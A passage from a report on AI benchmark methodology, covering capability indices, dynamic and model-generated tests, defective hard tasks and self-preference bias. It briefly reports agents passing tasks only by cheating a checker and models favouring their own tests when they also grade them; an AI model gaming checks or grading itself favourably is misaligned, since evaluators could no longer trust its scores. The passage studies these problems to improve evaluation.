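C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks are similarly hard has a steep slope and separates models only within a narrow range of capability.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They didn't need the rest because the benchmarks overlap. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B link the two models. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

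The typical error in predicting scores left out of the fit was about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to follow progress over several years but not to rank models that are close together. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. This trend didn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. Across 100 fits that each left out a random selection of benchmarks, it was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 a year. Using a different benchmark to set the scale also made little difference.

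Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. So a test that moved from images to code would favour Claude models even if no model changed.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which leading companies have published scores with other benchmarks. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison involved only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

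Two other weaknesses of the method would matter even more for a test that generates its own tasks. First, the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and such scores fit almost any high difficulty. Second, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much in the fit. A task generator that produces many versions of the same problem could distort a scale in the same way.

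The index has changed since the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a new way of fitting the index that also gives a 90% range for each model. Two models now fix the scale, where a benchmark did before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water are set at 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale.

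Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Wang and colleagues instead hold the difficulties of their anchors fixed, which keeps old scores stable but also preserves any mistakes in the original difficulties. Refitting can correct those mistakes, but a score published last year may no longer match this year's scale.

### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

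Benchmarks with changing tasks existed before language models could write those tasks. On Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, human writers look for examples that the current model gets wrong. Developers can train a better model on these examples, and the writers then look for that model's mistakes.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied whether models keep improving in such a process. In each round of their theory, developers train a model that is wrong on at most a small share ε of the current data. Human writers then find all the kinds of examples that this model gets wrong. The next round's data is an equal mix of the original data and the errors of each model so far. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

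The first three rounds help a great deal. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represents everything that matters:

1. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of all examples.
2. The second model trains on a mix in which half the data is the first model's errors. It is wrong on at most 1% of the mix, and so on at most 2% of either half. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all examples.
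3. The third model's data has three equal parts, and it is wrong on at most 3% of any part. It therefore shares at most 0.03% of all examples with the first model's errors and 0.06% with the second's.

The vote fails only when at least two of the three models are wrong, which happens on at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11% of examples. In general, this limit is 11ε².

Shirali and colleagues also proved that more rounds can't guarantee much more improvement. However many rounds there are, and however the organisers weight the data and the votes, in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, even though a perfect model exists. Progress can still continue after the third round. When ε is 1%, ε²/8 is about 0.001%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement below 0.11%.

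A model can start failing on old examples even though they are still in the data, because each round's examples count for too little to prevent it. By the hundredth round, the data has 100 equal parts, so a model can get one part completely wrong and still be right on 99% of the whole. Nolfi and Floreano raised a similar objection to the hall of fame.

A more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three groups of three rounds and takes a vote within each group, then among the groups. But it needs nine rounds of human work in a fixed order.

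Wrong labels make things worse, because writers who collect a model's errors can end up with mostly bad examples. Suppose 5% of examples have labels that are no better than coin flips, and a model gets 99% of the others right. It will be wrong on half of the randomly labeled examples, and these will make up nearly three quarters of its errors. Shirali and colleagues proved that when random labels are more common than ε, they can come to make up a large share of the data.

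To see whether progress stalls in practice, the researchers simulated the process with small neural networks on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (images) and SNLI (pairs of sentences). They used only examples that an earlier network had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. A program took the place of human writers by giving more weight to the examples that each network got wrong. On average, over 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentences, the error of the vote levelled off above zero. The results support the theory's account of training, but human writers might find more varied examples than a fixed dataset contains.

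The theory can measure progress only because it assumes a fixed collection of all the examples that matter. It also assumes that every model scores at least 99% on its own round's data when ε is 1%, whether or not the vote is improving. Dynabench's organisers have no complete collection, so they would need anchors or old models to measure progress.

### What easy tasks can still show

Tasks that every model passes, which several of de Jong's archives would remove, may still help compare models, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether a record of how a model solved easy tasks can predict how it will do on harder ones.

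The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. They called a task saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. For each new model, a prediction method received only the transcripts of saturated tasks that the model had solved, and from these it estimated the model's ability on the remaining tasks. The researchers had measured that ability separately with a relative of the Rasch model. The tasks covered science, maths, coding and cybersecurity.

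The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an earlier model of known ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26 (a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability), compared with 1.37 (about 1.2 units) for a baseline without transcripts. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as length, was not reliably better than the baseline.

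The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, as if AI had stopped improving. A baseline that added the usual half-year's gain would be fairer. The advantage was statistically reliable only in coding and cybersecurity, where the transcripts record many steps of work.

The method failed badly on five reasoning models from early 2025, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It underestimated their maths ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge only halved the squared error. The judge had learned what good work looked like from older models, which worked differently. So transcripts are least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is also when developers most need to know how much has changed.

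Even so, the results are a good reason to keep some easy tasks in an evolving test, along with full transcripts of how models solved them. The judge needs transcripts of old and new models working on the same tasks, so a task is much less useful for this once organisers stop giving it to new models. Easy tasks also show when a model has lost a basic ability, which harder tasks might miss. But they can't replace anchors of medium difficulty. Some models still fail those, so they measure progress without a judge having to interpret the work.

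## Whether generated difficulty reflects capability

Anchor tasks and old models can show that this year's tasks are harder than last year's, but not why. A task that every model fails may need a skill they all lack, or it may have the wrong answer key. Generated tests are especially prone to this problem because most of the systems in this report use models' failures to decide which tasks to write or keep.

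### The cases compared

| System | What the task writer is rewarded for | How answers are checked | What is kept | Outside evidence of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's test lists | Inputs that networks fail to sort | Exactly | Current lists | None for the lists, but a full test of the final network |
| De Jong's archives | Separating players | Exactly | Tests that make distinctions | The players' hidden numbers |
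| POET | Novel courses of moderate difficulty | By simulation | 20 active courses, plus a record of old ones | Walkers trained directly on the courses failed |
| COvolve | A low success rate for the current policies | By simulation, mostly with a check that a path exists | Every environment | Policies written without the easier stages failed |
| ACD | Interesting new tasks | By the writer's code or a language model | New tasks, solved or not | Human ratings, which the automatic scores barely followed |
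| AC/DC | No reward, but instructions that depend on pass rates | By the writer's code | New tasks that some model passes | Weak: archive results helped to choose models |
| R-Zero | Questions that split the solver's answers | By the solver's majority vote | Questions with moderate agreement | A fixed solver did worse on later questions, but the keys also got worse |
| DARC | A set success rate for the original model | By votes from a solver that can see the source | Questions with enough agreement | Other models ranked the difficulty levels the same way |
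| BenchEvolver | A low pass rate for the target models | By running code, with human review of the final test | Harder problems that pass the checks | Expert ratings, and lower scores for other models |
| HARDEN | A low score for one model | Against the original answer | The lowest-scoring version | None on other models |

A low pass rate is generally stronger evidence of limited capability when answers are checked more exactly. A list of numbers has only one sorted order, so a network that fails one of Hillis's tests has a real fault. Among the systems that test language models, BenchEvolver has some of the strictest checks and the best outside evidence. R-Zero sets its answer keys by vote, which makes its pass rates much harder to interpret.

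An exact check can confirm that an answer is right, but it doesn't guarantee that the task is hard for an interesting reason. A calculator can check the product of two 40-digit numbers, and a model that gets it wrong may only have skipped or misplaced a digit. The random software test that Wei and colleagues imagined also gives a definite pass or fail, but the result doesn't depend on skill.

### Four reasons for a low pass rate

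| Reason | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs more skill | A programming problem needs a new algorithm | Stronger solvers pass more often |
| It is ambiguous or wrongly scored | "Between 10 and 20" may or may not include 10 and 20 | Careful people disagree, or a correct answer fails |
| It strains a format or length limit | A solution needs 600 tokens and the limit is 512 | The pass rate jumps when the limit changes |
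| It exploits a quirk of the target model | Irrelevant legal wording throws one model off | Other models of similar ability pass |

Real benchmarks contain a mixture of these. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied the development records of Terminal-Bench 3, which gives agents practical tasks to carry out on a computer. Contributors submitted the tasks for review, so this is not an evolved test, but its failures are just as hard to interpret. Of the 639 tasks with scores, 125 had no honest pass. (The researchers didn't count runs in which they had told the agent to pass by any available route.) They then looked at each task's reference solution, logs and failed attempts:

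| Result of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution works, and the audit found no other fault | 78 |
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by cheating the checker | 4 |
| The evidence is insufficient | 21 |

Two tasks had a pass rate of zero for different reasons. On one, agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, even though the reference solution works. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any real work.

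Even the 78 surviving tasks may not be hard for the intended reason. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the reference solution. A working reference solution also doesn't show where the agents went wrong. Some agents may have spent most of their effort installing software and never reached the part meant to be hard.

### How selecting failures concentrates defects

Even if only a few generated tasks are broken, they can make up a large share of the hardest ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 (5%) are unsolvable by mistake. Every model fails those 50, as well as the same 95 (10%) of the 950 valid tasks. About 34% of the 145 tasks that no model passes are therefore defective.

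The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Valid tasks that every model fails | Defective share of the tasks nobody passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 72% |

The Terminal-Bench audit found a similar concentration. The 26 tasks with an identified fault make up 4% of the 639 tasks but 21% of the 125 that no agent honestly passed. If the 21 unresolved tasks are also faulty, these figures rise to 7% and 38%.

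Repeated search makes undetected defects more likely. If 1% of HARDEN's edits are broken in a way that its checks miss, a question with the full 44 versions has a 36% chance of including at least one broken version.

AC/DC requires at least one pass on each task. This removes impossible tasks but not those with other scoring faults, such as the task whose scoring accepted a false proof of Bertrand's postulate.

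Defects might also make a test worse at separating models. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write over 16,000 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and people's beliefs and intentions. Models with more rejected questions tended to write tests that separated models less well (correlation −0.62). The researchers conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous.

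That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six writers. Most of it comes from GPT-5-mini, which had the fewest rejected questions and the best separation. The correlation among the other five is only about −0.15. The researchers also measured separation after removing the rejected questions, so those questions can't have lowered it directly.

### Do model-written tests give the same rankings?

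Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether models understand negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The researchers kept only questions that they considered valid and whose answers people could agree on, then gave five models both versions:

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
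|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

The CondaQA figures are the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of a passage. The DROP figures measure how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

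The model-written version of DROP was much easier than the original, but the models ranked in the same order on both. On the model-written version of CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last. That could partly be chance, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 or 44 questions. Still, it shows that checking questions for validity is not enough to preserve a ranking. In a separate comparison, language researchers often preferred the model-written material to the original because it followed the guidelines more closely.

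GPT-4 Turbo's questions were not meant to defeat other models. Newer systems that select questions models fail can clearly write harder ones, but making questions harder doesn't by itself preserve the ranking of models. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement with a reference ranking varied sharply between subjects. Basing questions on real documents may help. According to *SHELF* (2026), Majurski and Matuszek found that tests written this way can reproduce the rankings from human-made benchmarks.

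### Do models do better on their own tests?

If a model writes a test and then takes it, a mistake in its answer key can raise its score. Suppose a model incorrectly classifies 1 as a prime number. It writes the question "How many primes are there up to 10?" and records the answer as 5. When it takes the test, it answers 5 and passes, while a model that correctly answers 4 fails.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much seven models gained on tests they had written themselves. They divided each model's score by the group's average to correct for test difficulty, then compared this ratio with the one on a human-made benchmark. The ratio was higher on the models' own tests by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above average on the one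 it wrote.

Wrong answer keys caused most of the bias, about 67% in mathematics and 80% in language. Subject choice and writing style accounted for the rest. These shares are approximate because the researchers measured the three effects separately and used o3-mini instead of human annotators.

One remedy is to have several models write the test. The models share ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. The final test gives more weight to writers whose results agree with the group's. This method raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but similar models could still swap places in the rankings.

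A test written by a model is more biased toward that model when the model also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation and grade the translations. When translating into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, each model on average ranked itself first. Using an independent grader reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

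The researchers explain that models write repetitive text in languages they know less well, and that each model handles its own repetitions best. They also report that the bias was close to zero with English and Korean prompts in a different task. This was true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about as large in English as in Bemba.

Other studies compare a model's scores on questions from its own company's models and from other models. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that models in all four families it tested had almost no advantage on their own family's questions. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that use online tools, the average advantage was only 0.5 points, but two models gained more than 25 points on their own family's tasks and two others lost more than 18. GLM-5.1, one of the two that gained, placed second overall but was only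 level with the third-placed model on other families' tasks.

Exact answer keys remove one source of bias but don't make every writer's questions equally hard. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules about software versions, takes its answers from two existing programs. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70.0% on them and 83.9% on those from other language models. Gemini may have written harder questions. A raw gap like this could reflect difficulty, favouritism or both, so Yuan and colleagues compared each model with the rest of the group.

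### Tests selected against one model

Selecting questions that one model fails creates the opposite bias. Phang, Chen and colleagues studied a method that removes questions from a large test if they are easy for a chosen model, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). The method trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, then discards every question that most of them answer correctly.

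They repeated this with 18 models and four datasets. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed a lot depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places on the test filtered using that model, and none moved up.

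The filtered tests contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed, and the increase was larger when the filtering model was stronger. Some of those questions may be genuinely hard, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, as the defect calculation would predict.

These models were small by today's standards, but a search against current models can be unfair for the same reason. BenchEvolver's hard problems lowered scores almost as much for models it had not targeted as for those it had. Kumaran and colleagues have not yet made that comparison for HARDEN.

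### Can a generated test catch a broken agent?

One use of a test is to detect when a change has made an AI system worse. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) deliberately damaged an airline customer-service agent in seven ways, such as removing its tool for cancelling reservations, deleting a rule or making it transfer every customer to a person. A language model had written 90 test scenarios from the airline's policy, three kinds for each of 30 requirements. Yadav compared these with 50 hand-written tasks and counted a fault as caught if the pass rate fell by more than ten points and the drop was statistically reliable.

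The generated test caught one of seven faults, and the hand-written test caught none. The undamaged agent passed 88% of the generated scenarios and 50% of the hand-written tasks, so the generated test was easier.

The main problem was averaging over all 90 generated scenarios, only 12 of which involved the cancellation tool. The undamaged agent passed eight of those 12, so removing the tool could lower the overall pass rate by at most 8/90, or 8.9 points, which is below the threshold. On the 12 relevant scenarios alone, the pass rate fell by 67 points.

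The hand-written test was even more misleading. The agent had passed three tasks that needed the tool, and it failed all three once the tool was gone. But its total rose from 25 passes to 27 because it happened to do better on other tasks.

The only fault the generated test caught was the agent's habit of transferring everyone. An exact check of the final reservation records mostly missed it, because in many scenarios the correct outcome was to change nothing. The exact check showed a 7-point drop, compared with 22 points when a language model read the conversations. An exact check can therefore be completely reliable about what it measures and still miss important behaviour.

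In a shorter trial with a retail agent, the hand-written test caught the transfer fault and the generated one missed it, so neither kind of test was clearly better. Yadav ran each scenario only once per version, and the same model played the agent, the customer and the judge. Chance also had a large effect on the results. When Yadav reran the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three times each, the undamaged agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts.

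The study did not evolve its scenarios to be harder, and greater difficulty might not have helped, because a scenario the agent already fails can't show that a new fault has broken anything. Variety was more useful: 30 routine scenarios caught no faults, while random sets of 30 that included unusual requests caught the transfer fault in 5 of 20 samples.

### Difficulty that people would not recognise

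A task can be a good test of a machine even if it looks easy to people. The sequence 0101 looks trivial, but it exposes the missing comparison in a faulty four-input sorting network. The tasks that are easy for models also differ from those that are easy for people, so a test made up only of tasks that people consider hard could miss important weaknesses. On this view, expert ratings like those in *BenchEvolver* are useful but not essential.

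This is a good argument against using human difficulty as the standard, but generated difficulty then has to be justified in some other way, such as by showing that training on the tasks improves performance elsewhere. *Skill2Env* (2026) describes a system that made 500 tasks harder in two rounds. With the same amount of training data, models trained on tasks from the later rounds did better on average across seven other benchmarks. Training on BenchEvolver's problems also helped slightly with other programming problems. However, Wei and colleagues got almost the same results when they stopped rewarding their bug writer for difficulty.

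Tasks that help improve models can still be poor at measuring them. If the tasks are used for measurement, scores on them should predict how well models do at something else that matters. AC/DC's archive met only a weak version of this standard, since choosing models by their archive results worked better than choosing them at random.

### Checks that would support a claim

The most direct check is to have someone else, preferably a person or a model from a different family, solve the task without seeing the answer key. In the earlier example, a check that caught 90% of the broken tasks and rejected no valid ones would leave 5 broken and 95 valid tasks that the tested models all failed, reducing the defective share from 34% to 5%.

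Models can look for flaws in a task even when nobody can solve it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models each wrote 44 questions, which models then criticised. Only 18% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions survived, while four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had all 44 of theirs survive. But a question that survives may still be flawed, because the critics may share the writer's mistakes. Even if the critics caught every flaw, 44 sound questions out of 44 would be compatible with a true defect rate of nearly 7%.

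People should also audit the hardest tasks separately, because a random sample of the whole archive can look fine even if a third of the unsolved tasks are broken. If reviewers examine 60 randomly chosen tasks from the hardest group and find no defects, they can be about 95% confident that the group's defect rate is below 5%. Such an audit still requires the expert judgement that Esposito and Zhang consider scarce, but much less of it than writing a whole test.

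The reviewers need to solve the tasks and run the scoring code, not just read the questions. Two reviewers checked 146 of the questions in Zheng and colleagues' study for fatal flaws. They gave the same verdict on 97.3%, but nearly all of those verdicts were that a question was fine. Between them they flagged five questions and, judging by these figures, agreed on only one.

The most convincing evidence would come from predicting results on real tasks that did not exist when the system wrote the test. Researchers could freeze a generated programming test, give it to models that had no part in its development, and use the scores to predict how well those models will fix software bugs that users report over the following months. For comparison, they would make the same predictions from an ordinary benchmark. If the generated test predicts better, its extra difficulty measures something useful,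 whether or not people would find the tasks hard.
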